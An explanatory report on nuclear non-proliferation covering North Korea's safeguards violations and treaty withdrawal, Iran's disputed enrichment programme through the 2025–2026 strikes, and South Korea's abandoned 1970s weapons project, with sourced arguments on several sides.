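The Soviet Union began helping North Korea with nuclear research at the end of the 1950s. It trained scientists and supplied a small research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, which came under IAEA safeguards in 1977. It also supplied hot cells, which are shielded laboratory units. According to IPPNW, an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, North Korea later admitted using them in 1975 to separate a tiny amount of plutonium.

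North Korea built its own nuclear plants from 1979, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. A reactor designed to produce 5 megawatts of electricity started up at Yongbyon in 1986. It used natural uranium and graphite, so it needed no imported fuel. North Korea soon began work on a much larger reactor of the same type and on a reprocessing plant, which it called a "Radiochemical Laboratory". Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, compares these reactors to the ones Britain used in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads. Britain had long since published the basic design of its reactors.

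North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying nuclear power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty's bargain thus attracted a government that seems to have cared more about getting the reactors than about the obligations.

New members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years and set political conditions, but faced no penalty beyond criticism. Until April 1992 the IAEA could inspect only the Soviet research reactor and a small experimental assembly, not the new reactor, which had been running since 1986.

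### How inspectors detected the undeclared plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA. The declaration included less than 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single reprocessing run in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant to collect particles. The IAEA had greatly improved its laboratory methods because of Iraq. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA staff recall that North Korea agreed to the wiping voluntarily, without realising how much it could reveal.

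The mix of isotopes in a reactor's plutonium changes the longer the fuel stays in. Plutonium and waste from the same run should therefore match each other and fit the operator's account of how long the fuel was in the reactor. North Korea's plutonium and waste neither matched each other nor fit its account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

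The samples also revealed when the reprocessing had taken place. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so whatever is in the plutonium afterwards has built up since then. For cleanly separated plutonium, to a close approximation:

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1

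The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 percent one year after the plutonium is separated, 10 percent after two years and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, all the samples would have had the same ratio. The inspectors found different ratios, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied this.

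The analysis proved that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) drew on intelligence as well as inspections and estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, a range that includes the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

The missing waste could have settled the matter. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage. In September 1992 it let IAEA officials briefly see one of the sites. This appeared to be a one-storey military building, but later information indicated that it had another level underground. North Korea refused further access on the grounds that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another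 country's intelligence. The agency replied that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection.

On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, a power the agency had never used to look for undeclared material in Iraq. The Board of Governors saw the satellite images and backed him. This was a success for safeguards, since a few samples had exposed a false declaration within months. It was possible partly because North Korea did not know the method, which any government planning to cheat today probably would.

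### The 1993 crisis and the Agreed Framework

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It accused the IAEA of bias and blamed American nuclear threats. The United States and South Korea had by then resumed a large military exercise. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no sanctions. In June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

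For another year North Korea allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor. The IAEA had wanted to sample the rods as they came out, to check North Korea's claim that this was the reactor's original fuel. If it was not, an earlier load and the plutonium in it were unaccounted for. The operators removed the rods so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history.

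The United States proposed sanctions, which North Korea had said would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, where the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, indicated that he would accept a freeze. Kim died soon afterwards, but the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| From 1994 | Freezes the reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel plant and work on two larger reactors, with IAEA monitoring. Remains in the treaty | Supply heavy fuel oil, ease trade restrictions, move towards diplomatic relations and give assurances against nuclear attack |
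| Before key nuclear components arrive | Complies fully with its safeguards agreement and lets the IAEA verify its 1992 declaration | Complete a significant part of two light-water reactors |
| Target date 2003 | Finishes dismantling the frozen plants | Complete both reactors, of about 1,000 megawatts each |

Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but they run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import. Its suppliers could have cut off the fuel if it cheated. South Korea was to pay more than half of the reactors' estimated $4 billion cost.

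American critics objected that North Korea would receive modern reactors for stopping work it should never have started, and that other countries might copy it. Supporters answered that the deal did not rely on trust, because the benefits would stop if North Korea broke the terms. Fischer found that no critic had a credible alternative. The IAEA was also unhappy, because it would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores.

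### Why the agreement collapsed

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied having said this. The consortium building the reactors suspended the oil deliveries from December, and North Korea cited the suspension when it ended the freeze. It began cutting the IAEA's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later.

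In one account, the failure was due to North Korean cheating, because a country that meant to disarm had no need for a secret enrichment programme. The Khan network had probably supplied centrifuges for that programme. North Korea had also refused even to discuss the work needed to verify its 1992 declaration. Some doubt remained about how far the enrichment had gone, and by 2007 American intelligence officials had become less confident about it. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, which made it hard to argue that the programme had been invented.

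Others blame the United States, arguing that North Korea kept a second route to the bomb as insurance against American bad faith. The first reactor was due to be finished in 2003, but builders poured its first concrete only in August 2002. The two countries had not normalized relations, and in January 2002 President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoirs that the enrichment intelligence was the "hammer" he had been looking for to shatter the agreement. But American hostility under Bush does not explain everything, because the suspected centrifuge dealings went back to the 1990s, before he took office.

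The timetable would probably have caused a crisis anyway. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it needed three to four years to verify North Korea's declaration. North Korea had to be in full compliance before the first key reactor components arrived, which was due to happen in mid-2005. Verification therefore had to start by about mid-2002 at the latest, and North Korea had not agreed to any of it. Postponing the hardest question until both sides had invested in the agreement made a freeze possible in 1994 but left the original violation unresolved.

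North Korea appears to have broken the agreement first, but ending the oil deliveries was a poor response, because the enrichment programme was still some way from producing a bomb and the frozen plutonium plants could restart quickly. The freeze had also achieved a good deal. Fischer wrote that the smaller of the two reactors under construction, rated at 50 megawatts and due in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year. North Korea never finished it. According to an appendix to the survey by Kristensen and Korda, the country's whole stock of separated plutonium is now about 40 kg, after six nuclear tests.

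### Withdrawal and the first test

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that all but one day of that period had already passed in 1993.

The article also lets each member decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" justify leaving. North Korea could therefore cite American hostility and the IAEA's supposed bias, although the dispute had begun with its own false declaration. Its safeguards agreement lasted only as long as its membership, so a valid withdrawal also ended the IAEA's right to inspect, even though North Korea still had the plants.

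It is still unclear whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's chronology, which runs to 2009, records no agreed statement on this by the treaty's members or the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other members do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid. In 2009, Security Council Resolution 1874 demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. The ambiguity lets other governments avoid conceding that North Korea is free of its obligations, but it has not brought inspectors back.

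In February 2003 the IAEA's Board again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in April expressed "concern". In September 2005, in talks with South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than three and a half years after the Board's report.

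Inspectors returned in July 2007 and confirmed that five plants had shut down under a new agreement. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove their seals from the reprocessing plant, and in April 2009 they left the country.

### Proposals to make withdrawal costlier

Most proposals accept that members have a right to leave, but try to deny those that do the benefits of having joined. The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) suggested that a departing state should stop using nuclear equipment and material acquired from abroad and, under IAEA control, dismantle these items or return them to the supplier. Everything the state had developed for peaceful purposes, including home-built plants, would remain under safeguards. The EU also wanted the Security Council to consider any withdrawal notice urgently and to discuss a special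 inspection.

The Security Council addressed part of this in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. According to the White House, the Council promised to take up any withdrawal notice without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed while it was a member. However, the Council only encouraged exporters to reserve the right to demand their equipment back, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*.

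Twelve countries, among them Japan, Mexico and Nigeria, made similar recommendations in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022). They argued that a country remains responsible for past violations after it withdraws because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty ends future duties but not liabilities already incurred. Eleven countries were still raising the subject two years later in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024).

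The treaty's members have not turned any of these proposals into a binding rule. Their review conferences work by consensus, and many countries without nuclear weapons see tougher withdrawal terms as another burden while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. After the 2010 conference, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported that these countries, especially the non-aligned ones, were not ready to accept such terms. The 2026 conference could not agree to criticise North Korea. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that Russia called the issue "closed", with support from Iran, which has itself threatened to withdraw. The final draft left out North Korea's weapons programme, but the conference still failed to adopt a document.

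Exporters can put a return clause in their own contracts without a consensus, and American law has required one in new nuclear cooperation agreements since 1978. The clause is hard to enforce because a reactor that has operated for years is radioactive and almost impossible to ship home, and a supplier cannot take back the training it gave. Threatening to cut off fuel and spare parts is more practical and could deter a country whose electricity depends on imported reactors.

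Stricter withdrawal rules under Article X would have had little effect on North Korea, which had built its own reactor and reprocessing plant and never received the reactors it had been promised. Permanent safeguards would have formally covered those plants, but North Korea was already obstructing inspectors while it was a member. The main weakness in its case was the Security Council's slow and divided response, which stricter rules alone would not have changed.

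### The arsenal in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier. The country may have produced enough fissile material for at least 90. Most of this material is probably highly enriched uranium, since its 40 kg of plutonium is only five of the IAEA's significant quantities. Estimates of the uranium stock range from 330 to 1,860 kg, which shows how little outsiders can establish without inspections.

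The IAEA now monitors North Korea through satellite images and published photographs. In April 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "very serious increase" in the country's capacity to make nuclear weapons, Euronews (2026) reported. In August the agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). North Korea had also completed the exterior of an extension to the original plant by late October, ABC News reported in *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Kim Jong Un has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

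## Iran: the disputed right to enrich uranium

Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it took effect in 1970, and its governments have long maintained that the treaty entitles every member to enrich uranium. The United States, which helped start Iran's nuclear programme, now wants Iran to give up enrichment. It joined Israel in attacking Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026. In December 2026 Iran was still a member of the treaty, but inspectors had not seen its most highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months.

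### American help before 1979

Iran signed an Atoms for Peace agreement with the United States in 1957. The United States supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor, which began operating in Tehran ten years later and ran on weapon-grade fuel. In 1974 the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, announced plans for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity, the output of about twenty large reactors. A West German company began building two of them at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf. Iran also bought a share in an enrichment plant in France and sent students to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to train as nuclear engineers.

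The United States and Iran were already arguing about fuel technology under President Ford. His administration wanted to sell Iran reactors and was willing to discuss reprocessing, but wanted a say in what Iran did with the resulting plutonium. Iranian negotiators objected to conditions that other treaty members did not face.

The 1979 revolution ended this cooperation. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran reactor, the German company abandoned Bushehr, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the French plant it had helped pay for. Iranian officials have cited these experiences ever since as proof that Iran cannot rely on foreign fuel. The argument has some force, although Russia later finished a reactor at Bushehr and has fuelled it since it opened in 2011.

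American help left Iran with a research reactor and trained staff. The centrifuge technology came later and secretly, from the Khan network.

### From Natanz to the Security Council

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large plant at Natanz, which turned out to be for enrichment, and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Building Natanz in secret was not clearly illegal, because Iran still followed the old 180-day rule on submitting designs to the IAEA. But inspectors then found that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium it had never declared and had separated a little plutonium, both of which broke its safeguards agreement.

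In late 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment in order to keep the matter out of the Security Council. It also applied an Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 without ratifying it. Arms Control Wonk's collection of posts, *The Iran nuclear deal, from first offer to last days*, recounts that American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted a secret weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The secret work therefore seems to have included weapons as well as fuel, at least until then.

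The talks with the Europeans broke down in 2005, and in February 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. That July the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions in December and added to them over the next four years.

In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for the Tehran reactor, which the United States had supplied in the 1960s. The reactor thus gave Iran a civilian reason for moving closer to weapon-grade enrichment. That May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States rejected the arrangement, partly because Iran had by then produced much more uranium and planned to keep enriching to 20 percent.

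### What the 2015 deal required

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The agreement lifted most nuclear sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program that went well beyond what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
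| Stock of enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg, weighed as the gas used in centrifuges | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | About 5,000 old machines enriching uranium, out of some 19,000 installed before the deal | 10 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing, and a redesigned reactor at Arak that would make much less plutonium | 15 years for the ban on reprocessing |
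| Inspections | An Additional Protocol, plus monitoring of centrifuge production and uranium ore | 20 years for centrifuge production, 25 for ore |

The permitted stock contained about 7 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the deal's dispute procedure could force a decision within 24 days. Critics thought this was long enough to hide small-scale work, while supporters replied that traces of uranium would remain.

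The main objection to the deal was that Iran could build a large enrichment industry once the limits expired, and that the deal would have made this industry legitimate. The deal also did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Supporters answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still bind Iran after 2030, and that a 15-year delay was better than anything sanctions alone had achieved.

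President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 "despite Iran's compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). He restored American sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran, so the European governments could not deliver the benefits they had promised. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. That April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

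The Trump administration expected economic pressure to produce a stricter agreement, but it produced none, and Iran's enrichment went far beyond what the deal had allowed. The critics had been right that the deal's limits were temporary, but after the American withdrawal those limits broke down years before they were due to expire.

### Does Article IV include enrichment?

Article IV protects each member's right to the peaceful "research, production and use" of nuclear energy. The right applies to all members equally, as long as they respect Articles I and II. Iran reads this as covering the whole fuel cycle, because producing nuclear energy requires fuel and the article excludes no method of making it. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands, all members without nuclear weapons, enrich uranium without being accused of breaking the treaty.

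The history of the negotiations also supports Iran's case. William Foster, the American arms control chief whose agency had negotiated the treaty, told a Senate committee in July 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. At the time, the American government did not believe the treaty reserved enrichment for a few trusted countries.

American officials now emphasise that Article IV names no technology. A member can enjoy nuclear electricity by importing fuel, as most countries with reactors do, so on this view it has no separate right to an enrichment plant. A country also cannot rely on any right to peaceful use while it is in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors for about 18 years. The Security Council's orders strengthen this position, because under the UN Charter they override rights and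 obligations in other treaties.

The conditional reading has a gap, however. Article IV refers to Articles I and II, on weapons, but not to Article III, on safeguards. A country could fail to report material without making a bomb. Article IV also does not specify who decides whether a member has lost its right, or how the member could regain it. The Council has taken on the role of deciding, but it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment without declaring that the right had ended.

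Iran has the stronger argument on the general right to enrich, since the treaty's wording, Foster's testimony and the practice of other members all support it. Its case is much weaker for enriching to 60 percent while withholding information from inspectors. It had no reactor that needed such fuel, and no other country without nuclear weapons was making it. Enriching to that level was a reason for suspicion but not in itself a violation, because the treaty sets no upper limit on enrichment.

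The 2015 deal avoided the dispute by letting Iran enrich uranium without saying that Article IV entitled it to. The deal also stated that the arrangement set no precedent for other countries. The dispute resumed when the Trump administration demanded an end to enrichment. In October 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said again that Iran would not give up enrichment, Radio Farda reported.

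### The Emirati and Saudi terms

In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory and accepted an Additional Protocol. American officials called these terms the "gold standard", but the Emirates can ask to renegotiate them if the United States gives another country in the Middle East better terms. South Korea has since built four power reactors in the Emirates, which run on imported fuel and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

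Saudi Arabia has obtained better terms. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did. The Trump administration nevertheless announced in November 2025 that it had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, and the two governments signed it in July 2026. DeCamp (2026) points out in *Senate Defeats Bid To Block US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* that the agreement leaves open the possibility of Saudi enrichment. The two governments would agree on their own safeguards instead of an Additional Protocol.

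The US Senate voted 50 to 49 against blocking the Saudi nuclear agreement on 8 December 2026. Opponents objected to its lack of tough measures such as snap inspections, according to *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026). Supporters considered the safeguards adequate and argued that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China. The Democratic sponsors plan to return to the issue when their party takes control of Congress in January.

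The threat of Chinese competition is real, and exporters faced the same difficulty after India's test in 1974. But the concession makes negotiations with Iran harder. Iran has consistently said it will not accept restrictions that apply to it alone, and the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) argues that Washington is "handing Tehran a reason" to reject an Additional Protocol. Iran's record of hidden nuclear work is a fair argument for stricter terms, but it is less persuasive when the United States is asking Iran to give up something it may let Saudi Arabia have.

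### How much uranium Iran had in June 2025

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, so:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

News reports usually describe this uranium as enough for ten bombs. JNS, an American news agency, adds that Iran would first have to enrich it further. That would not take long. By the same rough count of atoms as for reactor fuel, a plant that has reached 60 percent has already removed about 988 of every 993 uranium-238 atoms and needs to remove only about four more to reach 93 percent. A small number of centrifuges could finish the enrichment. Iran would also have to turn the gas into metal and build a working device.

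The evidence for this number is unusually good. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the material, or 98 percent, and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Iran had another 8,600 kg of uranium gas at lower levels of enrichment. Inspectors knew much less about Iran's centrifuges, because since February 2021 Iran had kept them out of the workshops that make and assemble the machines.

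### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place.

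The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and stopped its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president signed the law a week later. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that a domestic law did not change Iran's obligations under the treaty, according to UN News (2025).

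Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume. By then Britain, France and Germany had triggered "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 deal that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. The procedure was designed so that no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions. The old resolutions, including the order to suspend enrichment, returned on 28 September, though Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful.

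In November the Board asked Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement. FDD (2025), an American think tank critical of Iran, quotes Araghchi linking the cancellation to the restored sanctions. The snapback procedure restored the sanctions as designed, but this did not bring inspectors back.

### The war of 2026

In early February 2026 the IAEA asked to visit a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance. Iran answered that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

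American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi present to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. The attacks damaged buildings at Natanz and a heavy-water plant, and one hit a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The Arms Control Association reports that the war killed thousands of people but did not fundamentally change the state of the nuclear programme, which the 2025 strikes had already set back.

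A memorandum of understanding agreed in Islamabad in June was supposed to stop the fighting, reopen the strait and lead to a nuclear agreement within 60 days, but no agreement followed. By the autumn, it was unclear whether the war had even ended. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) called it "ongoing" in November, when the two sides were still arguing over how to reopen the strait, but the group's December issue says the memorandum ended it.

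Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites either. The IAEA visited the Bushehr power station in the first days of June, but Iran gave it no access to the other declared facilities during the period covered by its June report. On 24 June Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) described these visits as a key part of the interim deal. Iran's foreign ministry had said on 23 June that it had no such plan, Xinhua reported.

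### Back to the Security Council

The Board again found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026. Iran's envoy complained that the resolution ignored the access it had given to undamaged sites, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against and eight countries abstaining.

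The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes the American ambassador, who said the vote was necessary to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional", and Iran's ambassador, who said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis. Since Russia and China can each veto any resolution, the Council is unlikely to act. In 2006 they had allowed it to order Iran to suspend enrichment and then impose sanctions. The IAEA's procedure worked much as it had then, but the great powers no longer agreed to act on the referral.

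President Masoud Pezeshkian said later in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. He was treating inspections as something Iran can trade, whereas the IAEA regards them as an existing obligation. His position is predictable because Iran's government has little else left to offer.

In November, the agency was most concerned about the Isfahan plant that inspectors had been about to visit when the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, whether the strikes damaged it or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe it lies inside the tunnel complex. If it does, Iran may have an enrichment plant close to the uranium it would need for a bomb. The agency has no evidence that the plant is operating but cannot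 rule that out.

### The debate about leaving the treaty

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty for years, and the strikes gave them a new argument. In September 2026 a member of parliament proposed an urgent withdrawal bill, saying that membership only hurt Iran. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing its withdrawal earlier would bring further harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). North Korea, by contrast, left the treaty almost four years before its first nuclear test, but no enemy had just bombed its nuclear plants.

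The debate over withdrawal grew in November. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from Iranian state media, quotes a senior member of parliament who questioned the treaty's value after the attacks. On 23 November the chairman of the national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided on it, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper. There is no public sign that the leadership has decided. Threatening to withdraw is useful to Iran, but actually withdrawing could invite another attack and would embarrass Russia and China, which have defended Iran as a member.

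Talks were unlikely to settle the dispute. Vice President JD Vance had written to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct negotiations, but Araghchi said on 31 October that Iran saw no need to meet yet. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on domestic issues.

### Whether bombing inspected sites enforces the treaty

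Supporters of the strikes point first to the treaty's weak enforcement. The IAEA can only report a violation, and a veto can stop the Security Council from responding. Iran had accumulated more than ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium with no convincing civilian use for it, and two decades of resolutions and sanctions had not stopped it. The strikes stopped enrichment, at least at the known plants. Another government considering a similar programme would have to expect that it could lose its plants. Trump said in November 2026 that he was "totally convinced" that bombing had been necessary and that in the long term "it's the only answer", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

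Opponents reply that neither the treaty nor the Security Council authorised military enforcement. Israel, which began the attack, has never joined the treaty. IAEA General Conference resolutions treat an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of the UN Charter. Defenders can answer that these resolutions protect only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", and that Iran's could no longer be presumed peaceful. However, the Board had found that Iran failed to cooperate but had not found that it was building a weapon, and American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that they did not believe it was.

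A practical objection is that attacking plants under safeguards gives other governments a reason to disclose less and build deeper, since members that accept safeguards give inspectors the locations and designs of their plants. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under inspection, led Iraq to replace it with a secret programme. Iran is still responsible for its decision to refuse inspectors, and it had been reducing their access since 2021, four years before the first strike. But the strikes gave it a better excuse, and the danger to inspectors was real.

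Whether the attack was worthwhile depends largely on what Iran intended in June 2025. If it was about to build a bomb, the time gained by destroying its centrifuges was worth the loss of information. If it was keeping the option open as a bargaining position, as the American intelligence assessment suggested, inspections were the best warning of any change, and the attack ended them. The evidence so far favours the critics on verification. The IAEA had checked nearly all of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium before the attack, but since then it has not been able to say where any of it is. The strikes removed much of Iran's ability to make more, but the existing stock is large enough for several weapons if enriched further, which a small hidden plant could do.

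## Countries that stopped short of the bomb or gave it up

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25. In 2026 there are nine nuclear powers. Kennedy's figures were more of a warning than a prediction, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen "unless we are successful" (*The President's News Conference*, 1963), and a treaty that August did ban all tests except those underground.

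In 1957, American intelligence listed ten leading candidates for the bomb, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and expected Sweden to produce its first weapons in about 1961 (Potter 2010, *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*). None of the three has ever built a bomb. Potter also cites a count of 36 countries that have at some time carried out nuclear weapons activities, though most of them stopped well before they had a weapon.

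The treaty is only one possible explanation for why countries stopped short of the bomb or gave it up. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the sceptical view that countries join because they have little interest in the bomb anyway, so the treaty does not restrain them. The most useful cases for testing this view are countries whose governments wanted a bomb, or at least the option of one.

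### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1970 the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. The country's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, feared that Washington might abandon him, and he started a secret weapons project. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, describes a report to Henry Kissinger that Park had told Korean journalists his scientists were to build atomic bombs by 1977. The project depended on a reprocessing plant that South Korea was negotiating to buy from France. American officials calculated that the plant could yield 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, or 2.5 times the IAEA's significant quantity.

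South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, largely because Canada required this before selling it a power reactor. It kept pursuing the French plant, which the treaty allowed under safeguards. That September the acting foreign minister told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same even though it had not joined the treaty. Sneider based his objection on South Korea's location rather than the treaty, replying that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

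South Korea's need for reactors gave the United States a stronger argument. In July 1975, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* described a plan to warn South Korea that it could lose American nuclear assistance over the reprocessing plant. The most immediate loss would be a pending loan for its second American-built power reactor. South Korea's power program would not need reprocessing for years, so even officials who wanted a bomb might agree to wait. Canada also threatened to withhold its reactor. France put up little resistance, and one of its officials remarked that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". It wanted about $4 million to reimburse the French company. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes Canadian and French help as necessary.

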